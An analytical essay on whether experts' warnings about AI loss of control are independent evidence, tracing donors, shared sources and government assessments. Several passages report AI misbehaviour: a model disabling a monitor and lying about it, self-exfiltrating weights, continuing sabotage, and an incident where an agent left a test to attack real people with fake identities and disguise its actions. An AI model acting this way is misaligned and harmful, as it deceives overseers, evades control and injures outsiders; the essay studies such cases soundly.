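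CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order (人工智能发展与安全研究网络). Both versions of its founding document mention AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to people (灾难性或生存性风险), though the English text calls for warning thresholds for such systems and the Chinese text asks only for early warning.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, worked with Concordia on a framework for managing severe risks, and they published tests of Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from the British institute, and studied many of the same risks as British and American evaluators. If a Chinese laboratory finds dangerous behaviour in a Chinese model, that is new evidence, even if the software is British. But evaluators who use the same kinds of test may also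 miss the same dangers, much as a fault common to all thermometers would have misled Berkeley Earth.

### Money, books or the state?

American donors can't have caused the early Chinese concern. Huang's article is older than Open Philanthropy's AI programme, and Zeng's respondents answered a Chinese academic anonymously. Donors may have had more influence after 2023, when the dialogues gave worried scientists a platform, foreign allies and meetings with senior Chinese officials. That influence would explain why the scientists' warnings became so prominent, but not why the scientists were worried.

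Books and essays have had more influence. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 Chinese articles and posts about four recent Western essays on advanced AI. Two of the essays probably reached more than a million readers each through this coverage, and 85% of the articles described the ideas without taking sides. Only 43% mentioned the rivalry between the United States and China, although all four essays discuss it at length. One financial news service translated nearly all of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive but left out the paragraph that called the Communist Party a threat.

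Those essays all date from 2024 or later, so they can't have influenced Huang in 2015 or Zeng's respondents in 2021. But they show how easily an argument can reach China without a grant, and Bostrom's could have reached it the same way.

The accounts of Chinese concern are not fully independent of each other either. Singer and colleagues also wrote AI Frontiers' article on CnAISDA. One of them, Oliver Guest, suggested the study of Chinese media and supervised its author, who was a fellow at GovAI. Carnegie's then president signed the statement from the Venice dialogue. This doesn't make the accounts wrong, but most of them come from people who already wanted China and the West to cooperate on AI safety.

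The Chinese state funds these scientists far more than any American foundation does, so the argument that funding influences what scientists say should apply to it as well. Its priority is economic growth. Before 2023, a scientist had little to gain from the state by talking about extinction, which makes the earlier statements more credible. Since then, the subject has become useful to Beijing. It gave China a place at the Bletchley and Paris AI summits, and *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety.

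In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such remarks, treats this as good news, and it may be. Singer and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that the scientists behind CnAISDA were influencing the leadership. But a Chinese professor who warns of losing control now agrees with the head of state, so the warning is weaker evidence of what the professor thinks than it would have been in 2021.

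National interest is easiest to see where the experts disagree. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and CnAISDA's most prominent champion, accepts that AI could be catastrophic. Bengio has warned against openly releasing the most powerful models because anyone can then alter them, but Fu argued in a newspaper article that open models make problems easier to find. She may be right, but Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models, so a former Chinese diplomat would have had good reason to make that argument whether or not it was correct.

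Some of the scientists also make their own arguments. Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and he complained that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind. Russell proposes making machines unsure of what people want, but Zeng was asking why a machine cleverer than people would care what they wanted at all. He later told Concordia that such a machine might see people as people see ants, a comparison Western writers had used for years. Like Russell, he seems to have borrowed some of the argument and added to it. Zeng and Huang are therefore better evidence of independent concern than Yao, although Yao is more famous. Yao's earliest warnings in Carnegie's profile of him come from dialogues he convened with Bengio and Russell.

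### Chinese researchers who aren't worried

China's most prominent AI sceptics mostly doubt the claims made for current AI, rather than existential risk. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people take isolated successes out of context and promise too much. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed programme to build AGI, has called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance" (表面热闹,实质混乱). *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines similar doubts that these models will ever lead to general AI. These critics haven't rejected existential risk, because a scientist can think chatbots are a dead end and still fear whatever replaces them. If they are right, though, there is less reason to expect a catastrophe soon.

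Zeng's survey was about strong AI, and most respondents wanted people to build it. Daniel Fu misreads the survey when he cites it as evidence that most Chinese experts take a negative view of language models.

Chinese students have been much less worried than Zeng's respondents. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024. Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten humanity with extinction, and 64% disagreed. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. The students were not AI researchers, and some may have been guarded because they had to give their WeChat IDs to collect a small payment.

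The two surveys used different questions, so the gap between 17% and 68% may not mean that concern fell sharply in three years. Zeng asked whether strong AI would be dangerous, so respondents could say yes even if they thought nobody would build it for a century. Corvino and Li asked about AI in general, and only half of their students believed it would ever become more intelligent than people.

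## Government scientific assessments

Governments pay for their own scientific advice, so people who take AI risk seriously often cite official reports as confirmation that doesn't depend on donors' money. Since 2023 the British government, an international team under Yoshua Bengio and a United Nations panel have each published an assessment that covers loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people can't regain it. The assessors mostly conclude that experts disagree and that nobody can rule the danger out. They also relied heavily on people who were already worried, so their reports are weaker confirmation than they seem.

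### Who commissioned the reports and who wrote them

Britain published its papers on 25 October 2023, days before it hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. Staff at the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote the one that deals most directly with extinction, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). They spent about six months reading the literature, including preprints and blog posts, and consulting more than 50 experts. Of the 50 people they name, seven worked for Google DeepMind and one each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Another five came from groups that work mainly on existential risk or the safety of advanced AI, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The civil servants flagged one conflict of interest, warning that commercial incentives were "highly likely to influence" what industry figures said in public and in private.

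The governments at Bletchley also commissioned an international review of the science, chaired by Bengio. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had 33 writers. Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated experts to comment on drafts, as did the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia nominated a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The nominees could give only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text, so governments didn't write the report or endorse what it says.

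The UN's panel has the widest membership. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, reports that its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027.

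### What they conclude about loss of control

*Future Risks of Frontier AI*, a 2023 report from the UK Government Office for Science, found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could pose an existential threat. According to the report, many experts considered this very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. An AI system would have to gain control of something like weapons or financial systems, defeat people's countermeasures and prevent anyone from switching it off. The report's definition of an existential threat includes the collapse of society as well as human extinction.

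It is hard to tell how unlikely the experts thought an existential threat from AI was. The civil servants summarised the experts' view as "highly unlikely", and their paper includes the British government's scale of probability words, on which that phrase means 10 to 20%. If the civil servants were using the scale, these reassuring-sounding experts gave about the same estimate as Geoffrey Hinton, whom people quote for his alarming views. If they were using ordinary English, the experts may have meant a far lower probability.

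A companion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, is more openly one-sided. It states that it focuses on evidence for risks and acknowledges that some experts think those risks are overstated. Despite that focus, it calls catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed", in a passage quoted in the forum post *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*.

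The UN panel's main finding resembles the British one. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The lack of a guarantee is almost no evidence of how big the risk is, because nobody could give one whether the chance of disaster was one in a million or one in two. It would still matter to a regulator who expects companies to prove their products safe. The panel's other themes include economic effects, human rights, culture and child safety (UN News, 2026).

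The 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, found broad agreement that the AI of the time lacked the abilities to escape human control. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but worried about how bad it would be. The finding about AI's abilities at the time is more persuasive coming from Bengio's team than it would be from a sceptic.

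By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues had found early signs of the necessary abilities, though still at levels too low to be dangerous. They set out three conditions for losing control:

- AI systems must be able to undermine human control, for example by deceiving people, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down.
- They must tend to use those abilities harmfully, either because someone tells them to or because training gave them goals that nobody intended.
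- People must deploy them where they can do serious damage, such as in power grids or with free access to cloud computing.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to reach its goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what it had done. In another, a model copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. Most models that behaved like this did so crudely or got caught, and Bengio and colleagues thought that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They traced the remaining disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. They also concluded that the evidence was too limited to show whether today's misbehaviour would become more serious.

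### The same people again

Bengio led the international report, co-chairs the UN panel and reviewed Britain's discussion paper as an outside expert. Hinton advised the Government Office for Science in 2023, and he, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers to the international report in 2026. In all, six people whom the British civil servants consulted were also writers of or senior advisers to the 2026 report. A reader who already counts Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao as four worried scientists shouldn't count these assessments as three more sources that agree with them.

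The overlap does not in itself show dependence on effective altruist money. Bengio became alarmed when new chatbots appeared, and Ressa came from journalism. But at least six of the 33 writers in 2026 worked for groups that grew out of effective altruism or have taken its donors' money. Two were at Forethought, which William MacAskill co-founded, and the others were at GovAI, the forecasting group Epoch AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The contributors' list gives only current employers, so it will miss people who used to work for such groups.

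The contributors included two sceptics from Princeton, Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. They argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly enough for people to manage. Their involvement probably helps to explain why the report records so much disagreement. It doesn't show that they accept any particular statement, because the report carries a disclaimer that it need not represent the views of anyone who worked on it, including Bengio.

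The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new AI models for the British government, is part of the science ministry, so its money comes from taxpayers rather than effective altruist (EA) donors. Its senior staff have mixed backgrounds. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, helped found GovAI before she worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had also worked at OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, the first chair, was a technology investor, and Yarin Gal, the first research director, was a machine learning professor at Oxford. Some of the staff brought the safety community's ideas with them, which was hard to avoid because few people outside AI companies and EA-funded groups had practice in testing models for deception.

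AISI also helped to run the international report's secretariat, so those two bodies aren't fully separate sources either.

### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

The strongest complaints about donors' influence on government concern the United States. The Horizon Institute for Public Service used money from Open Philanthropy to place technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and pay their salaries. In early 2024, VentureBeat described reporting by Politico's Brendan Bordelon, who wrote that "a small army of adherents" to effective altruism had arrived in Washington and dominated its thinking about AI. An anonymous biosecurity researcher told him it was "an epic infiltration".

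The RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the US government for decades, drew much of the criticism. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had longstanding ties to effective altruism and sat on a trust that helps oversee Anthropic until the end of 2023. Members of Congress had raised concerns about a possible research partnership between RAND and the federal standards agency.

Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that effective altruist beliefs were not "particularly helpful" for AI policy, because they were a small group's assumptions about the world. He also said that RAND valued a mixture of views and that anyone could try to push an ideology there, but that it wasn't "set up to do that". His public criticism of the movement is some evidence that RAND's staff could disagree with their chief executive.

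Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, said that officials had worked on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" turned up, and that anyone who thought officials were being duped was wrong. Beall's company, Gladstone AI, takes no philanthropic money, but it sells AI training and testing to governments, so it benefits when they worry about AI. He was talking about AI risks in general, and Pentagon officials may well have spent years on unreliable or insecure AI without considering extinction. His statement is therefore better evidence that they took safety seriously than that they independently concluded that AI poses an existential risk.

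The influence of fellows in Washington can't explain the official assessments, because other governments and the UN commissioned them. By 2026 the United States was voting against the UN panel, so if effective altruists did dominate American policy in early 2024, their dominance was brief.

Influence over which questions people ask is harder to dismiss. The 2025 international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to focus on risks from the most advanced AI. They said they had consulted widely and that the UN panel would cover the broader concerns. No evidence shows that a donor influenced the change. Still, it made loss of control one of only eight risks in the report, and critics like Timnit Gebru object to this kind of choice.

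### Reviews and measurements

All three assessments mainly review other people's work. Reviewers can exclude weak studies, but they may still repeat ideas and errors from the studies they include.

Civil servants at the Government Office for Science had no EA funding, but they took much of their account of how AI might cause a catastrophe from the community around EA. They described three ways it might happen. An AI system might pursue its goals in harmful ways and resist correction, one company's AI might come to underlie many vital systems and then fail, or people might gradually hand over so much control that they couldn't take it back. They cited three works for these scenarios. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote one with colleagues. Ben Bucknall, who later led a chapter of the 2026 international report, co-wrote another. The third was a post on Yudkowsky's forum,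 LessWrong.

Reviews also cite each other. For instance, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) relies on the 2025 international report as evidence that experts disagree about loss of control.

Security officials have also raised the subject. The House of Lords Library quotes an October 2025 speech in which Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, mentioned autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He has no obvious connection to effective altruism, and agencies like his routinely look for threats. He said MI5 needed to "scope out" a potential future risk, but offered no new evidence that the risk was real.

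AISI can produce new evidence because it has access to the models. In one kind of test, its researchers check whether a model will continue sabotage that is already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 never did. The researchers urged caution because the methods are new and models increasingly notice that someone is testing them. But the results depend on what the models did, and another laboratory with the same access could repeat the tests. A tester's background matters less here than a reviewer's, although it can still affect which tests people run and which results they publicise.

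### A model that attacked strangers

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Researchers had been giving AI agents a hacking exercise in which each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the open internet.

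Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, accounted for nine of the 10. These were 21% of its 43 runs, compared with one run in 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When challenged publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

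The researchers had made such behaviour easier by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the filters that normally block hacking, and by not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs they had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed by staying within the exercise. But Mythos 5 also broke the limits in runs where it had everything it needed.

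In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulated environment for AISI to test the defence that the model thought the people were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets weren't real, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

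This evidence depends very little on who works at AISI. GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its rules. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the incident down, but its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also counted nine runs with unsanctioned actions. A sceptic might want a more hostile reviewer, since Anthropic has many ties to effective altruism and has itself warned about AI risk. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training improved them or because they had become better at recognising tests. If they were just recognising tests, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

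The incident is good evidence that a model can deceive and attack strangers without being told to, a harmful tendency that Bengio and colleagues list among their conditions for losing control. It also makes their February finding that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" look dated, because by July an agent had kept up a campaign of deception over many steps.

AISI's findings are much weaker evidence about existential risk. Mythos 5 was trying to finish the task it had been given, and nothing AISI reported suggests that it was pursuing power or its own survival. This behavior fits Norbert Wiener's warning about badly chosen goals better than it fits the idea of a machine with its own ambitions. The model also did not resist being stopped, and the researchers ended every run within an hour of the alert.

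Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that people will one day permanently lose control of AI. If an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening by now in a world heading that way, and a 60% chance in a world where people stay in control, it should raise the reader's estimate to about 14%. The same behaviour in ordinary use, with the filters on, would be considerably more alarming, but AISI found no clear sign of it outside tests.

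## The same conclusion or the same reasons

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao have warned that people could lose control of AI, and so has the International AI Safety Report. But they may have different dangers in mind, and their concern supports the argument popularized by Bostrom and Yudkowsky only if they accept its steps.

### The classic account

Bostrom and Yudkowsky start with a superintelligent machine whose goals differ from those its makers intended. They use three further ideas to explain how that could end in disaster.

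One is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's term for the claim that machines with very different goals would have the same reasons to seek power and survive. Almost any task is easier with more money, computing power and influence, and a machine can't finish its task if someone switches it off. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them, without any hostility toward the people in its way.

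Such a machine would also have a reason to deceive. While it is weak, it does best by behaving well, because people would correct or delete a machine that revealed its real goals. Passing a safety test would then be little evidence that it is safe. But if a dangerous machine is as likely as a safe one to pass a test, it is also as likely to fail, so anyone who dismisses good results for this reason should also dismiss bad results from that test.

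The remaining idea is a rapid intelligence explosion. Good had argued that machines could design better machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that this process would take only days or hours, which would leave people no time to learn from a mistake.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) summarise a version of the argument that doesn't rely on an intelligence explosion. In this version, AI systems will take longer series of actions without supervision as they improve, and their goals will probably clash with human flourishing, partly because so many goals require gathering resources. Supporters now cite training experiments as evidence that machines pick up unintended goals. In one experiment described in the 2026 international report, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they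 moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent had learned the wrong goal, but it wasn't seeking power.

### Six accounts compared

| Account | Source of harm | Steps to it | Time expected | Remedy | Place of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Superintelligence with unintended goals | It hides its goals, improves itself rapidly and takes power | No fixed date, but little warning | Solve the control problem before building it | Central; the default result |
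| Russell | A machine with a badly chosen objective | It resists correction so that it can reach the objective | No date; a breakthrough could come suddenly | Machines that are unsure what people want | A possible result of losing control |
| Hinton | Misuse, then AI that sets its own subgoals | It seeks control, and its copies pool what they learn | After 2070 (said in 2015); sooner since 2023 | None known in 2023; "maternal instincts" in 2025 | Prominent |
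| Bengio | Malicious users, or AI with goals of its own | Many people can afford powerful AI, and defences fail | 5 to 20 years from 2023 | Limited access and international control | One of several catastrophes |
| Chinese signatories of joint statements | Misuse and loss of control | AI copies itself, seeks power and deceives; people use it for weapons and cyberattacks | "Within our lifetimes" (2024); a year for some cyberattacks (2026) | Red lines, registration and audits | Existential risk in 2023 and 2024; no mention in London in 2026 |
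| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious instructions or unintended goals | Dangerous abilities, a tendency to use them and access to important systems | Uncertain | Layers of safeguards, testing and monitoring | Plausible to some experts |

All six accept that people could lose control of AI far more capable than today's and that the result could be catastrophic. They agree much less about what to do, and the remedy someone proposes often suggests what they think the problem is. Russell proposes machines that ask people what they want, but these wouldn't stop a terrorist from building one that doesn't ask. Limiting access might stop the terrorist, but the company that owned the machine would still have the problem Russell is trying to solve.

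Hinton told Rothman in 2023 that he didn't know what to do, and that climate scientists at least knew what a solution would look like. By the end of 2025 he had a proposal, which he explained to Zhao in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Nobody else in the table makes this proposal. He also told Zhao that misuse of AI by people was more urgent than a takeover by AI, though he had wanted to warn about a takeover when he left Google.

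The sources of the six accounts overlap. Bengio led the international report, and he, Hinton and Russell signed the Beijing statement, which supplies much of the Chinese row. Some of the dates also refer to different events. The Venice statement, which Noema reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, gives the coming decades as the timeframe for human-level AI, not for a catastrophe.

### One estimate, two different fears

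Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, invited experts to estimate the danger by putting probabilities on four statements:

- A: within 10 years, a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI.
- B: if so, someone would deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone would set it up in a way that gave it dangerous goals of its own.
- D: existing defences would prevent a catastrophe anyway.

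The risk is then roughly:

A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose two experts both put A at 50% and D at 75%. One fears only people, so she puts B at 40% and C at zero. The other fears only machines, so he reverses those two numbers. Both get a risk of 15%, and a survey that asked only for the total would show them agreeing. But if someone found a way to guarantee that AI never developed goals of its own, his estimate would fall to zero and hers would stay at 15%.

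Because the experts gave different reasons, they probably didn't copy each other, which makes their agreement stronger evidence. But they agree only on the total risk, and each reason has just one expert behind it. Similarly, if three inspectors condemn a house, one for its beams, one for its wiring and one for a gas leak, a buyer has good reason to stay away but only one inspector's word that the beams are rotten.

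The 2023 statement from the first international dialogue, published by Russell's research centre, CHAI, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, lists misuse, AI that escapes human control and even well-behaved AI that weakens existing institutions. The signatories believe that, "taken together", these dangers mean AI may pose an existential risk. As with the extinction sentence, a scientist worried about only one of the dangers could have signed.

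When experts agree on the details, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently, but it is also more likely that they didn't. If three inspectors all report the same cracked beam behind the same cupboard, the buyer has much better evidence about the beam, provided they all looked. But they may have heard about it from the same neighbour. Similarly, scientists who describe the same steps to catastrophe may have found a sound argument separately, or they may have learned it from a common source.

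### What copyists' mistakes reveal

Editors of ancient texts use shared errors to work out which manuscripts descend from which, much as teachers use them to catch copying. The most useful errors are peculiar ones that two scribes would hardly make separately, such as the same wrong name in the same place. A very common slip, like skipping a repeated word, is weak evidence.

The London declaration of 2026 is a modern example. Its English text ends with a warning that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published alongside the English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), gives the figures as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives (数千亿美元, 数千万条生命). A commentator who repeats the Chinese figures almost certainly took them from the translation.

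In arguments about AI, the peculiarities that suggest one author has read another are usually examples and vocabulary. Suppose there seems to be a 50% chance that an author has read a certain book. If 20% of the book's readers would repeat its odd example, and 1% of other people would think of it themselves, finding the example in the author's work raises that chance to 95%. Finding a point that 60% of the book's readers and 40% of other people would make raises it only to 60%.

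Shared peculiarities can show that a writer borrowed an argument, but their absence doesn't prove independence, because a writer can take an argument from a book and put it in fresh words. And someone who learned an argument from a book may have checked it carefully, as Goldman pointed out.

The test is unnecessary for Bengio because he names his sources. In the FAQ he again credits Hinton's argument about digital machines, and he refers readers to Russell's book for an example about fossil fuel companies. He also mentions *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 science fiction film. People can therefore share a source that has nothing to do with philosophy or donors.

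### Hinton on control

Hinton told Rothman that "there's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control". This is instrumental convergence, though he doesn't use the term here. He added that control needn't be physical, and gave the example of Donald Trump, who he said could invade the Capitol with words.

The wording doesn't look borrowed. Hinton refers to "subgoals", a term researchers have used since the early days of AI, rather than Bostrom's term "instrumental". His example comes from American politics, whereas a reader of Bostrom might have used paperclips. The similar content is also weak evidence of copying, because the point is simple enough that many people could reach it unaided. But Hinton had met Bostrom by 2015, so although the passage is good evidence that an eminent researcher finds the idea convincing, it is poor evidence that he reached it independently.

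Yann LeCun told Rothman that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone, not intelligence. That may be true of people, but it doesn't answer Hinton's argument that a machine would seek control because control is useful.

Hinton's remedy, giving AI maternal instincts, is far more distinctive. It develops the example of a baby and its mother that he gave in 2015. If other scientists start recommending it, they will probably have got the idea from him.

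### The Beijing red lines

The second passage is the list of prohibitions in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which scientists from China and the West signed in Beijing. Two of the five prohibitions concern serious cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. The other three closely match the classic account: AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, "unduly increase its power and influence", or mislead its designers and regulators about whether it would cross the other red lines.

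The vocabulary matches too. The heading "Power Seeking" was already a stock phrase in AI safety. Joe Carlsmith had used it in the title of a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite alongside Bostrom's book. The signatories, who include Hinton, also wrote about "digital intelligence" surpassing human intelligence, which is how he usually puts it.

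The obvious explanation is a common source. FAR.AI, whose funders include effective altruists, had organised the first dialogue with Russell's centre, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Chinese signatories accepted the list, and some may have improved it, but their signatures can't show that they would have drawn it up themselves.

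The later statement from Shanghai has a similar overlap. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, its signatories wrote that some AI systems already have the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Bengio signed the statement, and his team used both terms in the 2026 international report.

Statements that Chinese scientists make on their own are better evidence of how they reason. *Special Edition*, a 2025 issue of Concordia's newsletter, reports that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned that people could lose control through AI's "recursive self-improvement". This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, but the English phrase is not evidence of copying because it may be the translator's. A paper by Zeng, Guan and colleagues combines "existential risks" and "red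 lines", as does the Beijing statement, which Zeng had signed. But they also write that AI might help humanity achieve "unprecedented transcendence", a hope that does not appear in the statement's list of prohibitions.

### Which framings gain support

The accounts give the most support to the broad claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Misuse is also well supported, since Hinton, Bengio, the Beijing signatories and the international report all include it, although the classic account doesn't need it. Their agreement on misuse could come from experience with the same chatbots, in which case it is based on evidence about AI and not just on a shared book.

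The idea that AI systems can pursue unintended goals has strong support from tests such as the coin experiment. Counting its supporters adds little, because Russell openly took the idea from Wiener, and the international report cites Wiener's 1960 paper for it.

Instrumental convergence has eminent supporters, and Hinton's wording leaves some possibility that he discovered the idea independently. Bengio, Russell and the Beijing signatories had all encountered the safety literature, so their support is mostly evidence that the argument holds up when experts examine it.

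A rapid intelligence explosion has the least support. Hinton's argument about copying doesn't require machines to redesign themselves. Bengio says he is most concerned about a sudden jump in intelligence, but in his scenario a person finds the better algorithm. According to the international report, automated AI research could speed up a loss of control, but it isn't one of the report's three conditions. Zheng's warning about self-improvement comes closest to the classic account, but it leaves open whether the process would take hours or decades.

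## Grants to researchers who had already spoken

Donors close to effective altruism have funded research by Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, but apparently not by Geoffrey Hinton. Russell had warned about advanced AI in print before he received any of this money. Bengio received some of it before he had published such a warning, so the claim that the famous scientists spoke out before they got grants is wrong in his case.

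| Date | Public statement | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Russell asks in his textbook what happens if AI succeeds | |
| April 2014 | Russell warns about AI in The Huffington Post | |
| 2015 | Hinton tells a reporter he doubts people could control a more intelligent AI | |
| August 2016 | | $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy for Russell's centre |
| July 2017 | | $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy for Bengio's group |
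| January 2021 | | $11,955,246 more for Russell's centre |
| March 2023 | Bengio signs the pause letter | |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google and warns that AI could wipe out humanity | |
| June 2025 | | About $30 million from several donors for LawZero, Bengio's new non-profit |
| September 2026 | | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero |

### Russell's centre at Berkeley

Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) with the five-year 2016 grant. Open Philanthropy chose him because of views he already held. Its staff wrote in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that he seemed more focused on the dangers of advanced AI than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic" they knew of. Conn also noted in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that he had become a stronger advocate of safety research in recent years.

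The money still made a big difference to what Russell could do. He estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. But he had plans for most of that, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. Its grant averaged $1.1 million a year, more than half of the estimated first-year budget. Without the grant, Russell would probably have been just as worried, but he would have had no centre to help organise the first of the international dialogues with Chinese scientists.

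The Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, paid Russell before Open Philanthropy did. Russell had still spoken before either funder paid him, because the institute was founded in 2014 and he was discussing I. J. Good's intelligence explosion in his textbook by 2010.

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists a further $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the centre in 2021 with nearly $12 million over five years. The three grants add up to about $17.7 million.

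### Bengio took the money first

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal institute that Bengio led, now called Mila. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) says $1.6 million was for Bengio and his co-investigators. The other $800,000 was for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, two professors at McGill University. Bengio signed the pause letter more than five years later.

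Bengio's own accounts tend to start in 2023. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he began to understand the possibility of catastrophic risks roughly three years earlier. He may be honestly describing when the danger became real to him, since a researcher can accept money to study a problem without thinking it urgent. But a reader who knew only this account would wrongly conclude that he had no effective altruist money before he became alarmed. His 2023 denial of any affiliation with the two non-profits behind the open letters doesn't rule out such funding, because Open Philanthropy is a separate organisation.

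Bengio was interested in AI safety before the grant. He had proposed several research projects to Open Philanthropy, whose staff found "significant overlap" between his views and theirs. In a 2017 LessWrong discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter remembered him as "pretty dismissive" of the issue three years before and thought a Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another credited his student David Krueger, who ran AI safety meetups at MILA. A third said Krueger was also working with 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of effective altruism. Forum comments are weak evidence, but these were written around the time of the grant, and Bengio has also named Krueger as the person who first told him about the risk.

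People close to effective altruism seem to have interested Bengio in AI safety, and the movement's largest funder then paid for some of his research. Donors' money may have reached him indirectly even earlier, through funding for the conference.

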